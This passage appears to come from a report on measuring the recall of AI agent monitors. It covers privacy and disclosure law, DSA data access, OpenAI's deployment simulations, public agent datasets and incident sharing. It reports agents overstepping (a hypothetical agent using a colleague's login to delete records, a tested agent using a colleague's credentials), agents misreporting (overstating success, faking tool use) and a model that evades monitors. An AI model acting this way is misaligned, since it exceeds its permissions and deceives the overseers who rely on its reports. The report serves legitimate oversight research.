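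Reading by a machine also counts as processing. A company that uses an AI judge to reduce human reading therefore has to justify using nearly a million records when a random sample would have used 10,000. Regulators might accept that justification, especially if the judge runs inside the company and keeps no copies, but the tester should put it in writing before the test starts.

Sensitive data poses the hardest legal problem. The GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other matters unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. By that reasoning, one sentence about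 surgery could bring Ines's entire trajectory under the prohibition.

Ines could give explicit consent, but if the manager's emails mention the nurse's illness, nobody is going to ask the nurse for hers. The law has an exception for research, but it relies on further EU or national law. Germany, for instance, lets researchers use sensitive data without consent if the interest in the research considerably outweighs the person's interest in preventing that use. Testers who work across several countries have to check each country's law. Filtering out every trajectory that mentions health or religion would remove leaks of medical history, which are among the things a monitor most needs to catch, and the filter would still have to read the sensitive data to find it.

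The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since made its research rules more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research as any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether publicly or privately funded and whether commercial or not. A company's own monitor study could therefore qualify more easily than in the EU. People may also consent to a whole area of research when researchers cannot yet name the exact purpose. A controller reusing data for research need not notify everyone it collected the data from if that would take disproportionate effort, but it must protect them in other ways, such as by publishing the information it would have sent them.

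The Act's research provisions do not cover work that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. Outside approved medical research, they also do not cover work done to support decisions about particular people. Monitor tests can lead to such decisions. Suppose a reviewer finds that Ines's agent used Tom's login and tells the company, which suspends her account. The company has then used work it classed as research to make a decision about Ines. Testers need to decide in advance how they will respond to real harm they find, and may need a separate legal ground for reporting it. For sensitive data, UK law also requires the research to be in the public interest.

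Another part of the Act lets ministers write regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. Those regulations would apply only to services covered by the Online Safety Act, which Parliament designed mainly for social media and search.

### What American law lets a company disclose

The US has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR. The main obstacle to showing users' messages to outsiders is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It forbids companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the content of messages they hold for customers. The Act has no exception for research, but a company may disclose content with the right person's consent, or when disclosure is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the company's own rights and property.

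The rules are much looser for other records, such as timestamps and account details, which a company may give to anyone outside government. In the US, testers outside government can therefore measure coverage or time to detection far more easily than recall. For American government evaluators, the Act restricts both content and records unless they have consent, legal process or another exception.

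It is unclear how far the Act covers AI agents, since Congress wrote it for email and rented computing. The Act certainly covers Ines's email provider. The AI company holds her messages and files to process them for her, which resembles remote computing. But she sends her instructions to the company itself, so it could claim to be the intended recipient, and a recipient may consent to disclosure.

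The Act's remote computing provisions have another gap. They protect content only if the provider isn't authorized to access it for purposes other than storage and processing. A company whose terms let it train models on conversations could argue that these provisions don't apply. If courts agreed, users with the weakest privacy terms would also have the weakest protection under the Act.

A cautious tester would assume that the Act applies and get consent. If the AI company counts as a remote computing service, Ines's consent as the subscriber is enough, even for emails that other people wrote. This is far simpler than under the GDPR, where her consent does not cover the nurse's data. The Act sets minimum damages of $1,000 per person, so disclosing 10,000 people's trajectories without consent could cost $10 million, although some courts require proof of actual loss first.

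The Act applies to services offered to the public, so a company's internal agents raise fewer legal problems. This may be one reason outsiders have so far tested monitors mainly on internal traffic.

Companies must also keep their own privacy promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells users that only its staff and suppliers can see their conversations, sharing those conversations with a university would break that promise. The commission warned in 2024 that companies could also break the law by quietly rewriting a privacy policy to permit new uses of data they already hold. It is safer to change the terms openly and test only on trajectories recorded after the change.

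Health and financial data have separate federal rules. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the main health privacy law, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. It does not cover what Ines tells an AI company about her own surgery, or a veterinary clinic's records. But if a hospital gave an agent access to patient files, the AI company would normally have to sign a contract limiting what it may do with the files.

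HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify such files. A company can remove 18 kinds of identifiers, if it knows of nothing left that would identify the patient, or an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. Removing a fixed list of identifiers works best on tables. In a trajectory, details about the patient may be spread across emails, notes and the agent's reasoning, so testers would probably need an expert.

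The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act generally requires banks and other financial firms to give customers notice and a chance to opt out before sharing their personal financial information with unrelated companies. It also limits what the recipient may do with the data. The Act has exceptions for suppliers that help provide a service, which again makes it easier to share data with a contractor than with an independent researcher.

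A customer's contract may forbid a test that the law permits. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the AI company does not store their prompts and outputs once it has returned an answer. A monitor can still check each action as it happens, but no trajectory remains to label afterward. Other customers let the company keep data for a fixed time to detect abuse but forbid any other use. If banks and hospitals are more likely than hobbyists to insist on such terms, a recall estimate from the remaining traffic will leave out many of the settings where a missed harm would be most serious. Testers should report what share of traffic they could not sample for this reason.

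Companies that share cyber threat information may get some protection from liability, but that would not extend to whole trajectories of ordinary customers.

### What the Digital Services Act opens in 2027

Everything so far assumes that the company wants to cooperate. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a way to obtain data from a company that doesn't. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

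On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million users in the EU. OpenAI's new duties start in January 2027.

The most useful provision for testers is Article 40(4), which lets vetted researchers request non-public data. They apply through a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides. For OpenAI, that should be Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also explain why they need the data and publish their results free of charge. This vetting is separate from the accreditation that many trusted research environments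 require. Apollo Research would probably struggle to qualify because it sells a monitoring product, while a university team would not.

If the regulator approves, it sends the company a reasoned request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it does not have the data or that access would create serious risks to security or confidential information. If it asks for changes, it must propose an alternative. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that access is subject to safeguards for proportionality, confidentiality and trade secrets. The GDPR still applies, and a regulator might well approve access on a controlled system but refuse to let anyone download trajectories.

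Article 40(12) is open to more people, including researchers at nonprofits who have not been vetted. But it covers only data that is publicly accessible on the service, so it does not cover private trajectories.

Researchers may use Article 40(4) of the DSA only to study systemic risks in the EU or to assess what the company does about them. The listed risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, public security, minors and people's physical or mental well-being. The difficulty in using the article to study a monitor's recall is connecting the harm the monitor is meant to catch to one of these risks. The study otherwise seems to fit, because a monitor is something a company does about risk.

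A researcher could ask how often ChatGPT's monitors miss cases in which an agent exposes other people's private data. This request has a reasonable chance of approval, because privacy and data protection are fundamental rights and a fault in one widely used agent could affect millions of people. A request about forty deleted bookings at a clinic would be much harder to justify, because damage to one business is not on the list and does not look systemic. A study of agents that deliberately evade monitoring might come under public security, but the applicant would have to explain how a search engine creates that risk.

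Agent traffic may not belong to the designated service. Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. An agent that browses the web to compare insurance policies arguably does this, but Ines's agent searched her mailbox, edited code and logged in to a database, which no reasonable reading of the definition covers.

Two arguments support a wider scope. First, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that its decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Second, they point out that OpenAI must assess risks from the service's "related systems", which might include the chat function. An agent that runs in the same app, with the same account and search tools, could also be a related system.

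Snapchat's designation suggests the opposite, since the Commission designated its social network but not its messaging. The legal case for bringing ChatGPT under the DSA also rested on search. *Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, 2026) supported designation six months before it happened, but it treated ChatGPT's search function separately from its other features when arguing that ChatGPT is the kind of service the DSA covers.

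The first successful request for agent data, if there is one, will probably concern web-browsing runs inside ChatGPT in which private information leaked. The law does not seem to give researchers access to data from coding agents or from agents that businesses build through OpenAI's developer interface. It does not seem to cover Anthropic's traffic either, because the Commission has not designated Claude. It does cover Google's search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to study how Google's AI-written search summaries affect news sites. This is encouraging for research on AI features, though still far from reading what an agent did in someone's mailbox.

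OpenAI will also need a yearly independent audit of its compliance with the DSA. The company must give these auditors access to all relevant data and premises, a stronger right of access than researchers have. If OpenAI presented its agent monitors as a measure against a systemic risk, the auditors could ask for evidence that the monitors work.

### Courts, the accord's auditors and the SAFE AI Act

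A copyright case has forced OpenAI to hand over far more private conversations than any monitor test has used. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing the company in New York, and wanted ChatGPT logs that might show the model reproducing their articles. They first asked for 120 million conversations and later accepted a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that 99.99% had nothing to do with the case.

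In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs after removing identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI did not need each user's consent. The judges considered users' privacy but thought the limited sample, the de-identification and a protective order restricting who could read the logs gave enough protection.

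A tester would propose much the same safeguards, so the order is some evidence that they can be adequate. But a researcher cannot get such an order without a lawsuit to which the data is relevant, and the protective order stops the parties from using the logs for unrelated research. The logs were also ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which usually contain less of other people's mail than an agent's trajectory does.

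The case also shows why keeping test data is risky. For several months in 2025, an earlier order in the same lawsuit required OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. Anyone suing over an agent's mistakes would be interested in trajectories that reviewers have labelled "harmful". Testers can reduce the risk by setting an early deletion date and keeping only the counts, but they can't delete data once a court has ordered them to preserve it.

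The newest American initiatives would bring more outsiders into AI companies without clearly giving them access to user traffic. In September 2026, leading developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force in charge has told the developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. These auditors have no announced right to read users' trajectories, and a voluntary accord cannot override the Stored Communications Act, the GDPR or a customer's contract. Auditors who want to measure recall on real traffic should therefore have that access written into their contracts with the companies before they start. As contractors, they would at least have a better claim than independent researchers to the exceptions for people who help to provide or secure a service.

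The SAFE AI Act, which its three House sponsors published as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, would go further. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three main federal AI bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The evaluators might learn a great deal about a model, and perhaps about its monitor, but they would have no user traffic to examine because the model would not yet be deployed. If the government later wanted customers' trajectories, the Stored Communications Act could prevent it from getting them unless the final bill addressed that restriction.

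The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also promises mandatory incident reporting. Testers could try the reported failures on a monitor, though the reports would omit incidents that nobody noticed. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until the middle of 2028.

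The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that its sponsor has since revised, used broader language about access. It would have required large developers to give licensed auditors "sufficient access to company materials", according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. An auditor could have argued that this included the monitor's logs, though a company could have replied that Ines's mailbox belongs to her and is therefore not company material.

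## Testing with public conversations and developer-run replays

Some tests avoid most of these legal questions because nobody outside the company reads a private record. A company can use a new model to replay its users' conversations and publish only how often the model misbehaved. Outsiders can run the same test on conversations that users agreed to make public. OpenAI tried both in 2026 and compared the results with what happened in real traffic.

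Both of OpenAI's studies measured how often models misbehave. Neither tested how much of that misbehavior a monitor catches, but parts of the method can also be used to test monitors.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

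1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate model, which is awaiting release, write the next reply in place of the old one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
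5. After release, grade real traffic in the same way and compare.

Suppose Ines asked ChatGPT whether a supplier's price was fair, and the old model searched the web and answered. The candidate model receives the conversation up to and including her question, but not the old answer. If it claims to have compared five suppliers without looking any up, the grader marks the reply as lying about tools.

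The study covered about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four GPT-5-series models, recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the others. A GPT-5 model graded replies for 20 behaviours, from hate speech to falsely claiming to have finished work.

OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, any conversation with an attached file, and all conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer interface and the coding agent Codex. These exclusions reduce the legal difficulties but also remove almost everything that resembles Ines's trajectory.

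### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast error across the releases was a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7.

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered its forecasts publicly so that it could not adjust them to fit the results. It filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed a second set on 20 April. By then people were already using GPT-5.4, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published results are based on the second set.

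Williams and colleagues also tested a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. This forecast did about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better.

The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer in 8 of 11 cases. Over several releases, it correctly predicted whether disallowed content would become more or less common in 92% of cases with changes that large, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

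The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They calculate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 without those differences.

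OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. Harm in the earlier monitor example is well above that rate, at one in 10,000 trajectories, but deliberate concealment could be far below it. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 200,000 messages is still consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 67,000.

Registration does not let outsiders check the underlying counts. Williams and colleagues found that they had registered one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was. They corrected the figure and disclosed the mistake, but an outsider without access to the traffic would have had little chance of finding it.

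### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, while a chat reply depends mostly on the conversation. One agent run may include hundreds of tool calls. Letting an untested model use the real tools could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. If a company replayed Ines's request with live access, the new model might delete another forty bookings.

OpenAI therefore had another model make up the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 trajectories from its own employees' use of Codex, replaying work done by GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. The simulator had four aids:

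- the original run, so that it could give the same answer to the same tool call;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other runs;
- read-only access to network services.

To test realism, the team showed a judge model a real and a simulated ending to the same run and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the team had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, strengthening the judge as well, and both were based on GPT-5.4. A different judge might have identified the real ending more often.

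A simulator's response can be believable but wrong. Ines's agent looked for a password because the clinic's database had refused it access. If a simulator had let it in at the first attempt, the run would have looked realistic, but the agent would never have borrowed Tom's login. OpenAI checked for such errors by replaying GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real traffic.

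OpenAI could do all this because the code and services were its own. To replay Ines's run equally well, it would need to keep a copy of her source code and give the simulator access to her mailbox after she had finished the job. Customers might reasonably object to that even if no person read their code or email.

### WildChat as a substitute for private traffic

OpenAI tried WildChat, a public dataset that outsiders can use. In 2023 and 2024, its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. *WildChat* (2024) reports 1,039,785 conversations in the public release.

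In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They graded the replies for 19 behaviours and compared the rates with those in ChatGPT's private traffic. The WildChat estimates were usually within a factor of about three of the true rate, and 95% were within a factor of 11. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

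That is better than one might expect from such old, simple data. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that heavy users dominate WildChat. A larger release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later traffic, much of it not real conversation, and used only data from before September 2024.

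Sheahan and Carroll considered six behaviours most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Errors in the rates estimated from WildChat were about 37 times larger for these six than for the other behaviours. The true rates came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agent runs than Codex, so WildChat's accuracy for a full coding agent remains unknown.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's raw reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error across the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because the signs that a model was unsure appear in its reasoning. A monitor that looks for hidden intentions could also be much less accurate without the reasoning.

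A public dataset also lets researchers compare models from different companies, which cannot share private traffic with one another. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models, though switching to another OpenAI judge hardly changed the ranking.

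The comparison with private data is the most valuable part of the study for outsiders, because without it someone using WildChat would not know whether a result was likely to be wrong by a factor of three or a hundred. Sheahan and Carroll urge other AI companies to compare open datasets with their own traffic in the same way. Williams and colleagues caution that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models particularly well because it consists of ChatGPT conversations.

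### Personal details in WildChat

WildChat's users had to consent twice, and its creators ran software to remove names, email addresses and similar details before publication. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) still detected personal information in more than 70% of the queries they examined. This figure overstates the problem because it includes names in stories that may be fictional. But they also found a real passport number, access tokens for online services, and private emails that users had pasted in.

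Almost 15% of the queries touched on sensitive subjects such as sexual preferences or drug use. Software that looks for names and numbers does not detect these subjects.

Researchers could also link one person's conversations using the scrambled internet addresses in the dataset, as *WildChat* had warned. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a search tool for the dataset, describes a search for personal details together with the words "Visa Officer". The search led to several conversations from one address, whose user apparently worked for an immigration firm and had disclosed clients' sensitive information. The user had agreed to publication, but the clients probably didn't know about WildChat.

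According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, the creators took steps to remove more of this information after researchers told them about it. They could not remove it from copies people had already downloaded.

### Public records of coding agents

WildChat contains nothing like the long tool-using runs that an agent monitor reads. Researchers have since published several collections of real coding-agent sessions.

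*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and put the logs in public code repositories. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) downloaded the logs that GitHub displays for agents working on public repositories, without asking the developers to opt in. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines SWE-chat with chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory.

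| Dataset | Size | What it contains | Main weakness for a monitor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions from over 700 repositories | Prompts, replies, tool calls and some reasoning | Early adopters who chose to publish their logs |
| AgentLogs | 635,886 sessions from 40,565 repositories | Prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results, including failed runs | Nearly all from GitHub's Copilot agent |
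| SpecStory exports | 14,789 sessions from 1,441 repositories | Prompts, replies and tool calls | Only histories that developers left in public repositories |
| TraceLab | 4,265 conversations from 43 developers | Usage data, without prompts, tool inputs or agent output | Nothing for a monitor to read |

The sizes of AgentLogs and SWE-chat are not directly comparable, because a session is a single agent run in AgentLogs but may contain many runs in SWE-chat.

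Privacy problems remain in these datasets too. Baumann and colleagues removed personal details with the same process WildChat used and added a scan for passwords and other credentials. Richards and colleagues limited what they kept about each user's account but do not describe cleaning the logs. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which uses public sessions to simulate individual developers, warns that such records can contain private code, credentials and identifying details. Its researchers deleted the sessions their own participants had uploaded.

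Real misbehaviour is common enough in SWE-chat to be useful for measuring recall. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and the group's own traffic. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously weakened the checks on its work without permission, such as by merging unreviewed code. In 1.8%, it seriously overstated its success.

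At a rate of 1.9%, a set of 5,000 sessions would contain about 95 serious cases of weakened checks. If a monitor flagged 76 of them, recall would be 80%, and the other 19 would be among roughly 4,900 unflagged sessions. Reviewers who labelled a random 1,000 of those would find about four missed cases on average. In the earlier example, where harm was much rarer, reviewers would most likely have found none after labelling 10,000 sessions.

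The Transluce labels come from an AI judge. A second model argued against each serious finding, but people would still have to check some of the sessions that the judge passed.

Testers should also be careful about treating public sessions as harmless. Baumann and colleagues report that SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of attacks designed to evade monitors, uses SWE-chat transcripts as a realistic harmless baseline. If a tester assumed that 10,000 random SWE-chat sessions were all harmless, a monitor that correctly flagged the 190 or so with seriously weakened checks would appear to have a false alarm rate of at least 1.9%, 19 times the rate in the earlier example.

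Synthetic tests can also start from public sessions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 SWE-chat sessions partway through. An AI model then played the user and the tools, and steered each session towards a situation where the agent might overstep. With three agents and three situations, this gave 900 tests.

In one situation, the agent had to submit code, but the system rejected its credentials, and a colleague's working credentials were in a nearby file. This closely resembles what happened with Tom's login. The agent used the colleague's credentials in 1% to 6% of tests, depending on the model.

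A judge compared continued sessions, their originals, and scenarios written from scratch with other real sessions. It picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, about as often as the originals (43%) and more often than the scenarios written from scratch (29%). Testers could run a monitor on the trajectories in which an agent overstepped and measure its recall. The result would not show how often agents overstep in normal use, because the testers set up situations to tempt them.

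All of these sessions involve programming, mostly in public projects. They could help test whether a monitor notices Ines's agent changing code it shouldn't touch, but not whether it notices misuse of a mailbox or a client's database. Developers can also train their monitors on public datasets, which would make the monitors score higher on those datasets than on traffic they have never seen.

### Using these methods for monitors

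An after-the-fact monitor only reads finished trajectories, so a company can replay stored ones through it without simulating any tools. A monitor that blocks actions is harder to test because the run changes once it intervenes. If the monitor had stopped Ines's agent from using Tom's login, someone would have to simulate the rest of the run to see whether the agent gave up or tried to get access another way.

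Before releasing a new agent, a company could also replay past tasks with it and run the existing monitor on the results. This would show whether the monitor still works on an agent that behaves differently from the last one. The company could register the monitor's expected false alarm rate and recall in advance, then measure both again on real traffic.

However, an accurate forecast of misbehaviour is not evidence that the grader has high recall. Suppose an agent causes harm in 100 of every million runs, and the grader recognises only half of those runs, both in the simulation and in real traffic. The forecast and the measured rate will both be 50 per million, so the method will appear to have no error. OpenAI's studies have this limitation because they used the same graders before and after release.

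For the same reason, a drop in flags is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests in the card also suggest Astra behaves better. But the card reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour the monitor no longer recognises.

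Even if the grader were perfect, the size of the forecasting error would matter. In the earlier example, the monitor caught 80 harmful trajectories and missed 20. If the estimate of misses were off by a factor of 1.5, estimated recall would be between 73% and 86%, which many testers would accept. A factor of three would widen the range to between 57% and 92%. The errors for agent-related behaviours in WildChat were so much larger that a similar estimate based on WildChat would be useless.

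The comparison between public and private data may be the most useful part of OpenAI's work for monitor testing. A company could insert the same synthetic attacks into SWE-chat sessions and its own coding traffic, run its monitor on both, and publish the two recall figures. If recall was 80% on the public sessions and 60% on the private ones, outsiders would know that their own tests on SWE-chat overstated the monitor's recall on private traffic. No trajectory would have to leave the company. Outsiders could repeat the public test themselves but would have to trust the company's figure for the private one.

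## Using incident reports from sector information-sharing bodies

A company can also let others learn from a private trajectory by describing it. If the company behind Ines's agent discovered what had happened, it could report that a database refused the agent access, and that the agent then found a password in old email, logged in with a colleague's administrator account and deleted records. Another company could write trajectories that follow this pattern and see whether its own monitor flags them, without anyone outside the first company reading Ines's email.

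Banks, hospitals and technology companies already exchange descriptions of cyberattacks in this way, through ISACs.

### How an ISAC works

Most information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) serve a single sector. FS-ISAC's members are banks, insurers and other financial firms. Health-ISAC's members include hospitals and makers of drugs and medical devices, and IT-ISAC's members are technology companies. Members usually pay a fee and agree to keep what they receive confidential.

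Suppose a bank discovers that someone has emailed its staff fake invoices that install a password-stealing program. Its report to FS-ISAC would typically contain:

- indicators of compromise, which are traces that other banks can search for, such as the address of the server that the program contacts;
- the attacker's method, step by step;
- the damage and the dates;
- advice on how to block the attack.

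When a bank reports an incident to its information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), the ISAC's analysts can compare the report with those from other members and send out a warning that does not name the bank. If the warning includes a server address, other banks can search their networks for it within minutes.

Agents that misbehave on their own often leave no such traces. Ines's agent contacted no suspicious server and installed nothing, so a search for known addresses or files would find nothing. Only the description of its method would help another company, which would have to turn it into test trajectories.

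Each report carries a marking that limits who may see it. Most ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol, an international standard with four main levels. TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only, TLP:AMBER for people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know, TLP:GREEN for the wider security community, and TLP:CLEAR for everyone. A member could use a TLP:AMBER report to test its own monitor, but would need the sender's permission to publish the test cases or share them with a university. Outsiders may therefore see the test results but not the cases.

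The sender should also remove personal details. This is usually easy after an attack on a bank, because other banks need the server address but not the name of the employee who opened the invoice. Agent incidents take more care, since the harm may depend on who owned a password or a file. Replacing "Tom" with "a colleague who had not given permission" protects Tom and keeps the fact that makes the login harmful. This is easier in a written description than in a redacted trajectory, where Tom's name, signature and writing style may appear in dozens of places.

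### Who shares reports about AI

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. It was still under discussion in February 2026. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that a draft memo was circulating within the government and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He also wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had.

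IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that a new body is unnecessary because AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and nobody has created separate ISACs for phishing or malware. IT-ISAC's members already discuss AI threats in a technical committee and special interest groups, and the government can already send intelligence to ISACs through established channels.

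IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument is reasonable for criminal attacks that use AI. A bank needs to hear about a fake invoice whether a person or a model wrote it. The argument is weaker for agents that cause harm when nobody is attacking. A hospital's security team may have little use for a report that a coding agent used someone else's password, while the few companies that build agent monitors would want the details.

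Two federal initiatives from July 2026 do not fill this gap. One brings AI developers together with operators of essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. According to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), they share reports of software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems have found, to coordinate their responses. Those reports concern flaws in the operators' software, so they contain little information about how an agent behaves in a user's account.

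The other is ANCHOR-CI, a set of councils in which government and infrastructure operators discuss security. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), a notice marked TLP:CLEAR, explains that ANCHOR-CI replaces a council that the Department of Homeland Security disbanded in early 2025. The Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), a summary of the official notice, describes sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils that advise the department. AI companies could use a council to agree on what a report about an agent should contain, but testers would have to look for cases elsewhere.

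The most relevant arrangement is private. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that it covers:

1. vulnerabilities and weaknesses that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards;
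2. threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them;
3. capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving monitoring systems and designing evaluations. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have already exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum has used shared information to develop evaluation datasets on dangerous cyber and biological prompts.

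Ines's case probably would not qualify. The Forum limited the agreement to the most serious risks, and forty deleted bookings are not large-scale harm. A member could describe the case as a weakness that compromises the model's safety, but a trick that hides an agent's actions from a monitor would fit that category much better and be more useful to the other members.

The Forum argues that companies should report near misses and other minor events through voluntary channels like its own, because these events fall below the threshold for mandatory incident reports. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part creates a legal duty to report. A company that caught an agent trying to switch off its monitor might therefore tell its competitors before it told a regulator. Academics and independent testers would learn of it only if someone published it. The Forum plans to extend sharing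 to companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers.

### What the 2015 Act protects

American companies that exchange such reports rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets them share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the government for cybersecurity purposes, even where other laws might forbid it. It also protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a way of defeating a security control or the harm an incident caused. The Act would not cover the rest of Ines's mailbox just because one email in it contained the password.

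Before sharing, a company must check for personal information that is not directly related to the threat and remove any it knows is there. It can do this by hand or with software. In Ines's case, the company would have to remove the references to the surgery and the nurse's dismissal, but it could keep the fact that the password belonged to someone else.

Competitors who exchange information can attract antitrust scrutiny. The Act also includes an antitrust exemption that lets private companies exchange threat indicators, though it does not excuse price-fixing or dividing up a market. Much of what AI companies might want to tell one another, such as how often their agents overstate their success, is not a threat indicator. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) asked Congress for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share. Meserole directs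 the Frontier Model Forum, which says it designed its own system to comply with antitrust law.

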